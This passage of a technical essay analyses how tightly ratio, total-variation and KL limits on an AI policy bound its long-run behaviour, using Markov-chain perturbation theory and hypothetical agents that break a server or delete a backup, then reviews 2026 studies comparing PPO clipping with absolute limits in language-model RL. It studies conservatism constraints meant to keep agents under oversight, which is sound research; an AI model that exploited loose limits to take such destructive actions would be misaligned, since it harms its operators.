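*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also leaves out the scale, because its method tunes λ as it runs. Tuning can correct for the overall size of the auxiliary rewards, but a single λ can't reproduce a scale that differs from state to state. That is a loss only if the designer wants an agent with more ability to be free to make larger changes.

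A designer who wants to keep the scale can divide by the larger of the scale and a fixed minimum. The penalty is then proportional in ordinary states and absolute where the agent has little ability left. But to choose the minimum, the designer must decide how large an absolute change in ability is acceptable, and the scale was meant to avoid that decision.

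## What perturbation theory says about small changes

A limit on each decision does not by itself tell us how far behaviour can move over many decisions. A response may have thousands of tokens, and an agent may run for months. Perturbation theory, the mathematics of how small changes in a calculation's inputs affect its result, covers both cases. For relative limits, it gives poor results over a long response. Its long-run results are surprisingly good, but only for processes with few states.

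### A response of many tokens

Suppose a limit applies to every token, whatever text comes before it. Over the whole response, total variation distances at most add up, KL divergences add up in expectation, and probability ratios multiply.

| Limit on each token | Limit over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ 0.001 | total variation ≤ 0.63 |
| KL ≤ 0.01 nats | KL ≤ 10 nats |
| Ratio ≤ 1.2 | ratio ≤ about 10⁷⁹ |

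Schulman and colleagues get the total variation figure from a coupling, which means that both policies draw their choices from the same random numbers. If the policies are at most d apart at every token, the random numbers can be matched so that the two choose the same token with probability at least 1 − d. They then write the same T tokens with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ, so

total variation over the response ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ ≤ T · d

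With d = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, the middle expression is 0.63.

A policy can reach the full factor, as with the twenty-token command earlier. For example, if each of a text's 1,000 tokens has a reference probability of 5/6, the policy could produce that text with certainty.

A relative limit on each step protects against a single rare harmful act much better than an absolute limit does. Suppose an agent could delete the backup with one action at any of 1,000 steps, and the reference policy does so with probability 0.000001 at each step, or about 0.1% over the run. A ratio cap of 1.2 on each step lets the probability over the run rise to only 0.12%, while a total variation limit of 0.001 on each step lets it rise to 63%.

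Even when ratios do multiply, most responses come nowhere near the largest possible ratio. Differential privacy has the same problem, since each query to a database may change the probability of an answer by a limited factor and an analyst can ask many queries. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, explain that the product of the factors is the best possible guarantee if it must hold without exception. Allowing a small extra probability δ makes the factor much smaller. By an earlier theorem that they quote, if each step's ratio stays between 1/c and c, then every event E satisfies

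p(E) ≤ F · q(E) + δ, where log F = T · (c − 1) · log c + log c · √(2T · log(1/δ))

With c = 1.01 and 1,000 tokens, plain multiplication gives a factor of about 21,000, which would let a one-in-a-million event rise to 2%. With δ set to one in a million, the theorem's factor F is only 5.8, and the event can rise to at most about seven in a million. This bound is tighter because tokens with ratios above one partly cancel against tokens with ratios below one. With c = 1.2 the theorem is much less useful because F is still about 10²⁹. The theorem also adds nothing for events far rarer than δ.

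Combining both kinds of limit at each step helps further. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a total variation limit on every step, on top of the usual privacy limit, tightens the overall guarantee. A short calculation shows the size of the effect. If each token's ratio stays between 1/1.2 and 1.2 and its total variation distance is at most 0.001, its KL divergence is at most

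2 · 0.001 · log 1.2 ≈ 0.00036 nats

The total KL divergence over 1,000 tokens is at most 0.36 nats, while the ratio limit alone allows 16.6. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance over the response at 0.43, compared with 0.63 under the total variation limit alone.

Adding up the KL divergences of individual tokens before converting to total variation distance gives a much tighter bound over a long sequence than converting each one first. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 each. Converting each token's KL with Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation of at most 0.0071 per token. These add up to 29, which is useless as a bound because total variation can't exceed 1. Adding the KL divergences first gives at most 0.41 nats, which converts to a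 total variation of at most 0.45. With a fixed KL limit per token, this second bound grows only with the square root of the sequence length. The paper uses this to tighten the bounds on how much an update can improve a policy.

### Long-run behaviour

For an agent that never stops, the total variation bound approaches 1 and the other two grow without limit, so all three eventually become useless. Yet the agent may spend almost the same share of its time in each situation as before, because the effects of old decisions can fade.

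The standard model for this is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each entry P(i, j) of its transition matrix P is the probability of moving from state i to state j. If the process can get from every state to every other, the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value, wherever it starts. These shares are the stationary distribution, π.

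Consider an agent that maintains a server. When the configuration works (the safe state), the agent breaks it with probability u = 0.0001 per step. When it is broken (the bad state), the agent repairs it with probability v = 0.01 per step. In the long run, breakages and repairs must be equally frequent, so

share of time in the bad state = u / (u + v) ≈ 0.99%

Adding 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) to the probability of a breakage raises the long-run bad share by almost nine percentage points, to 9.9%.

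The standard absolute bound allows for this magnification. It has the form

change in π ≤ κ · (largest change in any row of P)

where κ is the condition number and a row holds the probabilities of leaving one state. If both changes are total variation distances, the two-state chain has κ = 1/(u + v), as Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016) calculate in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*. In the server example, κ is 99 and the bound is 0.099, close to the actual change of 0.089.

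The condition number measures how slowly the process forgets. At each step, the new transition probabilities displace at most 0.001 of probability compared with the old ones. The old chain then carries this displacement forward, and in the two-state case it shrinks by a factor of 1 − u − v = 0.9899 per step. The total is

0.001 · (1 + 0.9899 + 0.9899² + …) = 0.099

*Perturbations of Markov Chains* (2024), a survey, describes this way of splitting the difference into one contribution per step as the classical approach. There is also an exact version, which *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses to compare networks of language models with a reference chain:

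π′ − π = π′ · (P′ − P) · D

P′ and π′ belong to the changed chain. Each entry D(i, j) is the number of extra visits the original chain makes to state j, over all future time, when it starts in state i rather than in its long-run mix of states. A chain that quickly approaches its long-run mix has small entries in D and a small condition number.

The number of states matters less than how easily the process moves between them. Abbas and colleagues compare a ring with a star. On a ring of n states, where the process moves to each neighbour with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays put, one of their condition numbers is n/4, or 100 for a ring of 400 states. In a star, where every outer state leads straight back to the centre, the same condition number depends only on how quickly the process leaves the outer states, so it is the same for a million outer states as for ten.

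*Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1994) gives a bound on how much long-run shares can change. If the process reaches some particular state within h steps on average, wherever it starts, then no share can change by more than 2h times the largest change to any row. For example, if an agent's session restarts from the same state with probability 0.01 at every step, h is at most 100, so changing each row by up to 0.0001 can change no long-run share by more than 0.02. Regular restarts therefore make an absolute limit on each step much more effective.

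Researchers have proposed many other condition numbers, but the choice among them makes little difference. Ipsen and Meyer show that the main ones are small multiples of each other, and *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) identifies the smallest one that is valid for every possible change.

A small absolute change can still be a disaster for a rare state. In an example from Ipsen and Meyer, the probability of entering a third state from either of two others rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The third state's share rises from about 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁴ as well. This is negligible as a share of total time, but it is a ten-thousandfold increase. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) gives a bound that shows the reason:

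relative change in state i's share ≤ (longest average time to reach i) · (largest change in a row)

The server takes 10,000 steps on average to break, so adding 0.001 can increase the bad share by up to ten times its old value. The actual increase was nine times the old value. Since rare states usually take a long time to reach, their shares are usually the most sensitive in relative terms.

### A relative bound without a condition number

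The mathematician C. A. O'Cinneide found in 1993 that relative changes behave differently. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains*, state the theorem as follows. Suppose two chains with n states have zeros in the same places, and every other probability of moving from one state to a different one changes by a factor between 1/c and c. Then no long-run share changes by more than a factor of

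cⁿ

The relative bound does not depend on how quickly the process forgets its starting state. In the server example with c = 1.2, the worst case is that breakages become more likely by a factor of 1.2 and repairs less likely by the same factor. The bad share then rises from 0.99% to 1.42%, a factor of 1.43, and the bound is 1.2² = 1.44. If breakages and repairs were both a million times rarer, the condition number would be 99 million instead of 99 and the absolute bound would be useless for any realistic change, but the relative bound would still be 1.44.

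A formula for the stationary distribution explains why. Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, use Freidlin and Wentzell's version. The share of a state s depends on the diagrams that have one arrow out of every other state, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to s. Each diagram's weight is the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. The share of s is the total weight of its diagrams divided by the total weight of the diagrams for all states. With two states, the bad state's only diagram has a single arrow with probability u, and the safe state's has a single arrow with probability v, so the bad state's share is again u/(u + v).

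Every product has n − 1 factors, and there are no subtractions anywhere in the formula. If each factor changes by at most c, the sum for a given state can rise by at most cⁿ⁻¹ and the total can fall by at most the same factor. The share therefore changes by a factor of at most

c²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

For two states this bound equals cⁿ, but for more states it is larger, and the exponent Thiede and colleagues give is too small. For example, a server might pass from safe to faulty to bad, with a probability of 0.001 for each step towards bad and 0.1 for each step back. Changing all four probabilities adversely by a factor of 1.2 raises the bad share by a factor of 2.06, which is more than 1.2³ = 1.73 but just within 1.2⁴ = 2.07. The corrected bound still needs no condition number and still grows exponentially with the number of states.

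The condition about zeros matters as much as the exponent. If the reference policy never breaks the configuration, any relative limit keeps the breakage probability at zero, so the bad share is also zero. An absolute limit can allow the breakage probability to rise to 0.001, which gives a bad share of 9.1%.

The theorem requires a lower limit on the probability of every transition as well as an upper limit. The ratio caps discussed earlier, including the one that quantilizers satisfy, restrict only increases. Under such a cap, the agent could stop repairing the server. Its probability of leaving the server broken would rise from 0.99 to 1, a ratio of only 1.01, and the bad share would become 100%. An absolute limit of 0.01 would also allow this. Developers who want a guarantee about long-run behaviour therefore have to prevent useful actions from becoming much rarer, as well as harmful ones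 from becoming more common.

Irreversible harm should be measured by the average time until it occurs, not by its long-run share of time. If nothing can restore a deleted backup, the long-run share of time without it is 100% under any policy with a positive chance of deleting it. If the probability of deletion is 0.0001 per step, the average time until deletion is 10,000 steps. A ratio cap of 1.2 allows this average to fall to about 8,300 steps, while adding 0.001 to the probability reduces it to about 900.

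### From the policy to the transition matrix

Developers limit an agent's choice of actions, while these theorems concern transitions between states. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, give the formula that connects the two. If the policy takes action a in state i with probability p(a | i), the probability of moving from i to j is

P(i, j) = Σ p(a | i) · (probability that action a leads from i to j)

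where the sum runs over all actions. Only p changes when the policy changes. If every p(a | i) stays within a factor c of its reference value, so does every term of the sum, and therefore so does P(i, j). Transitions that are impossible under the reference also stay impossible. A ratio limit on actions is thus a ratio limit on transitions with the same c.

For example, suppose the agent runs a risky command with probability 0.0002 while the server works, and half of these commands break the configuration. The probability of a breakage is 0.0001. If the agent runs the command 1.2 times as often, that probability rises to 0.00012. The argument depends on the environment responding to each action as before. It would fail if, for instance, users learned to take advantage of the new policy.

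An absolute limit passes through in the same way, because moving 0.001 of probability between actions can move at most 0.001 between next states. Zhang and Ross combine this with an absolute bound:

change in π ≤ (K − 1) · (average change in the policy)

Both changes are total variation distances, and the average is over the states that the old policy visits. K is based on Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps the process takes to reach a state drawn at random from its stationary distribution. This number is the same wherever the process starts. For the server it is about 100, so K − 1 would be 99, the same as the condition number.

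But K is the largest Kemeny constant of any possible policy, not just of the two being compared. If some policy would almost never break or repair the server, K is enormous, however quickly the two compared policies move between the states. The bound therefore explains why slow-moving processes are fragile, but in most realistic settings it would be far too large for choosing a limit.

### Transitions that matter and transitions that don't

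O'Cinneide's bound gives no useful limit if even one transition probability changes from zero to positive, and the absolute bound applies the sensitivity of the most sensitive transition to all of them. Thiede and colleagues found a bound between these extremes that uses a separate sensitivity for each transition.

Let Q(i, j) be the probability that the process, starting from state i, visits state j before it returns to i. They prove that a small change in P(i, j) can change the logarithm of a share at a rate of at most 1/Q(i, j), and that for at least one share the rate is at least half of that. A new route from i to j therefore makes little difference if the process usually gets from i to j anyway, but it can change the shares greatly if the process almost never does. In the server example, the sensitivity is 10,000 for breakages and 100 for repairs.

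For larger changes, the bound is

|log(π′(m)/π(m))| ≤ Σ |P′(i, j) − P(i, j)| / Q(i, j)

for every state m, where the sum runs over all pairs of different states. Q must now be calculated from a matrix S whose entries are no larger than those of either chain. Where the entries of S do not add up to 1, the remainder is the probability that the process stops. Calculating all the sensitivities takes about as much work as calculating the stationary distribution itself, and no other choice of sensitivities could be more than twice as good.

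An absolute limit can force entries of S to zero. If each probability may fall by up to 0.001, S must be zero wherever the original probability is below 0.001, including the server's breakage probability of 0.0001. S then contains no route from safe to bad, and Thiede and colleagues point out that no general statement about the error is possible in such cases. With an allowance of 0.01, the repair probability could also fall to zero, and the bad share could be anything from 0 to 100%. A relative limit with a floor divides each probability by at most c, so S keeps every route in the original chain.

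The main illustration is a particle that moves between neighbouring positions on a ring with two valleys. It falls into a valley easily but seldom crosses to the other. As the number of positions grows, crossings become exponentially rarer, and all eight condition numbers in a standard survey grow exponentially. But the sensitivity to the probability of moving from one position to the next never exceeds 7.5. Sensitivities are very large only for direct jumps between distant places, such as the two valleys. An agent that seldom switches between two styles of work would be similar. Small changes within a style would hardly affect its long-run behaviour, but a new way of switching could change it completely.

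Solan and Vieille instead require small ratios only for frequent transitions. They first find the group of states that the process leaves least often, and calculate how often it leaves. A transition is frequent if it occurs at more than a small fraction ε of that rate under either its old or its new probability, using the old stationary distribution in both cases. Frequent transitions must keep their probability to within a share β, while rare ones can change by any factor as long as they stay rare.

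In their example, a process moves among three states. From state 1, it usually moves to state 2 but moves to state 3 with probability 0.001. From states 2 and 3, it always returns to state 1. The perturbed process moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 0.01 and otherwise still returns to state 1. The table compares the bounds on the relative change in state 3's share.

| Method | Change in state 3's share |
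|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.0005% |
| Sensitivities of Thiede and colleagues | at most 2% |
| Average time to reach state 3 | at most 2,000% |
| O'Cinneide's ratio bound | no bound, because a zero became positive |

The process spends only one step in 2,000 in state 3, so what it does there hardly affects the shares. The bound based on travel times does not reflect this, because state 3 takes about 2,000 steps to reach.

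Solan and Vieille's own theorem does not cover this case either, because its constants are so large. It guarantees that each share changes by at most 18βL, where L = Σ C(n, k) · kⁿ for k from 1 to n − 1, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n states. L is 27 for three states, and the theorem then requires ε to be below about β/2,187. Since β must also be below 1/8, the new transition could have a probability of at most about 0.00005, not 0.01. In this example, their bound is tighter than the one based on travel times only when state 3 follows state 1 less than about twice in a million. With ten states, guaranteeing shares to within 10% would require frequent transitions to match to about four parts in 10¹⁴. The theorem is still valuable for the idea that changes in rarely visited states need not be small.

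The theorem, like an average KL limit, does not rule out a single disaster in a rare situation, such as deleting the only backup during a visit to state 3.

Solan and Vieille do bound other quantities that can matter more for safety. Under the same conditions, the average length of a visit to any group of states changes by a factor of at most 2n², where n is the number of states, so the limit is 18 for three states. If the group consists of broken configurations, this would limit how much longer each breakage lasts on average. The probabilities of entering each outside state when the process leaves the group also stay close to their old values.

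### Why the exponent rules out language models

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that a language model is exactly a Markov chain. Its state is the text in its context window, the recent tokens that it can read. Each new token gives a new state, and when the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The paper proves that such a chain has a unique stationary distribution, so the theory above applies.

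The number of states is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the window's length. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues calculate that the transition matrix has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, which implies more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ states. With an exponent of this size, the relative bound guarantees that no share more than doubles only if every token's ratio is within about 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰ of one, a margin far smaller than a computer's ordinary rounding errors.

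The bound becomes useless even for small models. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model that writes only zeros and ones and reads only the last three digits. In the long run it moves among eight states, so a ratio limit of 1.01 keeps the share of time it spends in each state within a factor of 1.15 of the reference. With a window of ten digits there would be 1,024 states, and the same limit would allow a factor of about 700 million.

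The absolute bound does not fill the gap, because a language model can be very slow to forget its starting state, especially at a low sampling temperature, which favours its most probable tokens. The toy model reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2. Slow forgetting makes the condition number large, even with only eight long-run states.

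For one class of chains, the number of states does not matter. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. The ratio of two shares in such a chain is a product of ratios of transition probabilities along any path between the two states. If no two states are more than D steps apart, a relative limit of c therefore keeps each share within a factor of

c²ᴰ

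*Improved quantum volume estimation with transducers and amortized quantum walks* (2026) has a theorem of this kind. It requires relative changes below 1/(32D), however many states there are. In a reversible star with a million outer states, D is 2, and a limit of 1.2 keeps every share within a factor of 2.07. But the argument doesn't apply to a language model, which isn't reversible because it can add a word to a text in one step but can't remove it in one step.

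A developer could instead describe an agent with a few broad states, such as "server working" and "server broken". The exponent is then small, but each move between states now takes a whole message or command instead of a single token. If a message has 200 tokens, a ratio limit of 1.2 on each token allows the ratio for the whole message to reach about 7 × 10¹⁵. Keeping the message's ratio within 1.2 would require a limit of about 1.0009 on each token. The two-state chain is also only an approximation, because the agent's next move depends on everything in its context window, not just on whether the server works.

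## Ratio limits and absolute limits in language model training

A ratio limit protects against a single rare disaster much better than an absolute limit does. Yet in 2026 several research groups argued that developers should replace the ratio limit in the standard training algorithm for language models with an absolute one. They wanted each update to be reliable, so they used the rollout policy as the reference. This is the recent version of the model that generated the current batch of responses.

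### How PPO clips ratios

The ratio limit comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. PPO weights each token by its advantage, which measures how much better the response turned out than expected. In GRPO, a popular variant, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage A of every token in a response is that response's reward minus the group's average reward.

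Let q be a sampled token's probability under the rollout policy and p its probability under the policy in training. PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities:

(p/q) · A and clip(p/q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and ε is usually about 0.2. If A is positive, raising p improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the token adds nothing to the update. If A is negative, the same applies to lowering p until the ratio reaches 0.8. PPO never blocks a change that brings the ratio back towards 1.

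Qi and colleagues argue that this rule restricts the wrong tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, although the probability has changed by only about 0.01. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, it has changed by 0.19, but PPO doesn't clip the ratio because 0.808 is just inside the allowed range.

In their view, PPO wrongly relies on one token to measure how far a whole distribution has moved. Total variation distance is half the average of |p/q − 1| over tokens drawn from the rollout policy, but PPO checks |p/q − 1| only for the sampled token. In the rising example, if the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion, the true average is 0.02, but a single sample gives 0.0099 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and 99 in the remaining case. In the falling example, the true average is 0.38, but 99 samples out of 100 give 0.19.

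An earlier remedy, known as Clip-Higher, raises only the upper limit on the ratio. DAPO, an open training system from 2025, raised it from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8 to preserve entropy, the variety in the model's choices. Li and colleagues cite a finding that equal limits on both sides reduce entropy even when the rewards are random. Clip-Higher slows this loss but hardly helps a very rare token, whose probability can now rise from 0.0001 to 0.000128 instead of 0.00012. A token with a probability of 0.08 could gain 0.4 only if ε were about 5, which would remove the upper limit for every token with a probability above one sixth.

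### What the policy improvement bound requires

The theoretical case for an absolute limit rests on the bound given earlier. The true gain from an update falls short of the estimated gain by at most 2ξ · T(T − 1) · D², where ξ is the largest possible reward, T the number of tokens and D the largest total variation distance in any state. The proof shows why the bound depends on the differences between probabilities rather than their ratios.

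The estimated gain treats each token's change on its own, as if the model would write the rest of the response as before. The error is therefore the average, over the rollout policy's responses, of

reward · Σ (ratio at token t − 1) · (1 − product of all later ratios)

At any one token, the average of |ratio − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so it is at most 2D. The total variation distance over several tokens is at most the sum of the distances at each token, so the same average for the T − t later tokens together is at most 2(T − t)D. Token t therefore contributes at most 4ξ(T − t)D², and summing over all tokens gives the bound.

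A huge ratio on a rare token has little effect in this calculation, because the average weights it by q, and q · |p/q − 1| equals |p − q|. A ratio limit would also give a guarantee, since total variation distance is at most ε/2 if every token's ratio stays within ε of 1. But it would forbid many updates that leave the guarantee intact, so the theorem suggests that ratio limits are stricter than necessary.

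Qi and colleagues also prove that the shortfall is at most 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variation distances along a response. This bound is much tighter when the changes are concentrated in a few positions. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens, ξ = 1, and the two policies differ at only one position, by a total variation distance of 0.01. The worst-state bound then allows a shortfall of 200, while this one allows 0.04.

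Neither bound justifies the thresholds that developers use. With a limit of 0.2 per token and responses of 16,384 tokens, as in most of the group's larger experiments, the worst-state bound allows a shortfall of 21 million, though the reward only ranges from −1 to 1. Developers can use the theory to choose which quantity to limit, but they have to find the threshold by experiment.

### An absolute limit in place of clipping

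Qi and colleagues' alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), leaves a token out of the update only if the update would move p further from q and the two policies already differ by more than δ in that situation.

The simplest version measures the difference as |p − q| for the sampled token, which understates the total variation distance if other tokens have changed more. A fuller version tracks the 20 most probable tokens, which held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. Both performed about equally well, as did versions that set a threshold of 0.05 nats on the KL divergence averaged over the rollout policy's tokens.

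Yao and colleagues use the identity mentioned earlier, that |p − q| ≤ δ is the same condition as

|p/q − 1| ≤ δ/q

The ratio may therefore move further for rarer tokens. The table shows the range of probabilities that each limit permits.

| Rollout probability | Ratio within 0.2 of 1 | Difference ≤ 0.2 | KL ≤ 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000008 to 0.000012 | 0 to 0.20001 | 0 to 0.049 |
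| 0.08 | 0.064 to 0.096 | 0 to 0.28 | 0.021 to 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.346 to 0.654 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.922 to 1 |

Because q never exceeds 1, an absolute limit of 0.2 permits everything that a ratio limit of 0.2 permits, including the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues criticize PPO for allowing. The threshold of 0.15 in their stability test would block that fall, as would the KL threshold. But four of their five larger experiments used 0.2 for the total variation version, so those runs tested a limit that was looser on less probable tokens and hardly tighter on more probable ones.

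The limits differ most in how fast a rare token can become common. Suppose each limit held strictly, each update raised the token's probability as far as allowed, and the rollout policy was then replaced by the latest model. Raising a token from 0.00001 to 0.5 would take 60 updates with a ratio limit of 1.2, 44 with Clip-Higher's 1.28, five with the KL threshold and three with an absolute limit of 0.2. Actual training doesn't meet these assumptions, because the model would seldom sample such a token, and because PPO and DPPO only stop a token from pushing its own probability further, so updates from other tokens can still move it.

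DPPO also judges the direction of an update from the sampled token alone, which can be misleading, as Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, point out. Suppose three tokens have rollout probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training has changed them to 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. A good response contains the token that is now at 0.15. Its probability is already above the rollout value, so DPPO blocks a further increase. But the increase would mostly take probability from the token at 0.8, and so bring the two policies closer together. The proposed rule instead predicts the change in KL divergence from the sign of

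(p − q for the sampled token) − Σ pᵢ · (pᵢ − qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Here this is 0.05 − 0.23 = −0.18, so the update goes ahead. The researchers report better training across model sizes and levels of numerical precision.

### Which updates cause collapse

The test described earlier, on 1,460 solvable mathematics problems, also examined whether training needs a limit. In each round, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote eight responses to each of 64 problems and was updated four times using them. Without any limit, the gap between the probabilities in training and those in generation kept growing until accuracy collapsed, even though language model training uses very small steps. Accuracy collapsed even earlier with CISPO, which capped the ratio's weight at 3 but still updated on every token. DPPO kept the gap small and reached almost perfect accuracy.

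Qi and colleagues then looked for the updates responsible for the collapse. They removed the limit and blocked only updates in which a below-average response pushes down a token whose probability has already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, which is good evidence that these updates caused the collapse, although they made up at most 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 did not stabilise training. The researchers suggest that penalising tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages its knowledge, but they did not test that explanation.

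However, the experiment does not show that absolute limits work better than ratio limits. A token whose probability has fallen by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping at 0.8 would also block all of these updates if it measured the ratio from the rollout policy.

Training without a limit does not always fail. Yao and colleagues tried it in six settings, and performance dropped in three. In the clearest case, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 25% to 17%. In some of the other settings, training without a limit did very well, and a hard cutoff made the results worse.

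*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a method that never compares the model with the rollout policy. The method skips tokens whose probability under the current model is extreme, since updates on them can change the distribution most. Over 500 steps on arithmetic puzzles and mathematical reasoning, it was about as stable as GRPO, while GRPO without ratios or clipping collapsed.

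### Removing the limit for rare tokens

Removing clipping only for rare tokens is a better test of the case against ratio limits. Qi and colleagues did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with Clip-Higher as the baseline. The model learned much faster without clipping on tokens whose rollout probability was below 0.1. In the baseline run, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15.

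The faster learning came from letting rare tokens fall, not from letting them rise. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but brought little gain in speed. Removing both gave fast and stable training. So besides stopping a token on its way from 0.0001 to 0.01, as in the example, clipping also slows the removal of rare tokens that appear in bad responses. An absolute limit of 0.2 never restricts such a removal, since a token with a probability below 0.2 can't lose more than 0.2.

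The group also listed the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often in good responses and the 50 it clipped most often in bad ones. Both lists contain digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which the researchers take as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning. But both also contain "the" and "in". Ranking tokens by how often they are clipped favours common ones, so the lists are weak evidence about which tokens matter.

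### Larger experiments

Qi and colleagues next trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Across five combinations of model and training technique, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and ended with higher scores. Training collapsed with GRPO in one of the five combinations and with CISPO in another.

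The 30-billion-parameter models use only some of their parameters for each token, which worsens the mismatch between the generating and training software. Developers often correct this by forcing both to use the same parameters for each token. Even without this correction, DPPO did better than GRPO and CISPO did with it.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a numerical comparison in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on about 17,000 problems and averaged each model's accuracy over 16 attempts at the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. "Base" models have had no training beyond predicting text. CPPO, their method, uses an absolute limit that varies along the response.

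| Method | Limit | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Clip-Higher | ratio | 27.9% | 8.9% | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| CISPO | none | 28.8% | 11.9% | 29.6% | collapsed |
| DPPO | absolute | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| CPPO | absolute, varying | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |

DPPO beat ratio clipping in every comparison, by 11 points with the largest model but by only 0.3 with the smallest reasoning model. On the three smaller models, no limit worked slightly better than DPPO's absolute limit. The case for an absolute limit is therefore strongest for large models, where it avoids both collapse and slow learning.

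The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same problems used for the comparison, which inflates every method's results, perhaps most for an unstable method. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Xiangxin Zhou co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced DPPO.

### Limits that depend on a token's position

A change at one token alters the text that all later tokens build on, so in the proof of the bound, a change at token t counts in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens still to come. Mao and colleagues therefore set the limit at token t to δ/w, where w falls steadily from 1 at the start of the response to 0.8 at the end. The limit starts at δ, as in DPPO, and loosens as the response goes on. With δ = 0.15, it rises from 0.15 to about 0.19.

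A second rule makes the method stricter. CPPO keeps a running total of how far the two policies have differed at each token so far, and reduces the next token's allowance once the average passes a threshold. With an average threshold of 0.015, suppose the first 100 tokens differed by 0.016 on average. Ignoring the small effect of w, the next token's allowance is

0.15 + 100 · 0.015 − 100 · 0.016 = 0.05

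instead of 0.15. If the average had been 0.0165, the allowance would be zero. DPPO, by contrast, lets the policy use its full allowance at every token. With these settings, the bound on the shortfall is an eighth of DPPO's, although it is still far too large to guarantee anything.

Accuracy was 1.9 to 5.6 points higher than DPPO's, with the same δ and the same measure of difference. Each rule also helped on its own. When the researchers kept the same varying limits but assigned them to positions at random, scores fell, which supports the idea that order matters. Replacing total variation distance with KL had little effect.

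### Limits between a ratio and a difference

BandPO, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a single limit on divergence to calculate a separate range of allowed probabilities for each token. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability the token can have within that limit, found with the two-outcome calculation used earlier for the ceilings on rare actions. The main experiments used a KL divergence limit of 0.05 nats. This limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens change far more than ratio clipping does, though less than an absolute limit of 0.2 would, and it is stricter than either for a token with a probability near 0.99.

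The group trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each experiment three times. Average accuracy on competition mathematics was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with Clip-Higher, but the result depends on the size of the limit. For the 3-billion-parameter model, limits of 0.03 and 0.10 gave accuracies of 20.4% and 20.3%, no better than Clip-Higher's 20.5%.

BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall as ordinary PPO-style clipping, but it almost never stopped tokens with a probability below 0.2 from becoming more likely. Such cases made up about a fifth of all clipping under fixed ratio limits, and they reached 60% in the first 50 steps under ordinary clipping. Entropy ended at about 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with ordinary clipping.

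Li and colleagues also loosened BandPO's limits on common tokens to match Clip-Higher's, and average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points in all four models. This is modest evidence that common tokens need a tighter limit, the half of the argument that DPPO's larger runs barely tested.

A plain absolute limit may not be the best choice either. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several divergences on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, and most of the others did better than total variation. The best version multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by the token's rollout probability. Its average score was higher than standard ratio clipping's by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding.

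This version is even less like a ratio limit. If the limit on q · |log(p/q)| is 0.05, a token with a rollout probability of 0.01 can rise to 1, since 0.01 · log 100 is about 0.046, but a token at 0.99 can fall only to about 0.94.

### Penalties in place of cutoffs

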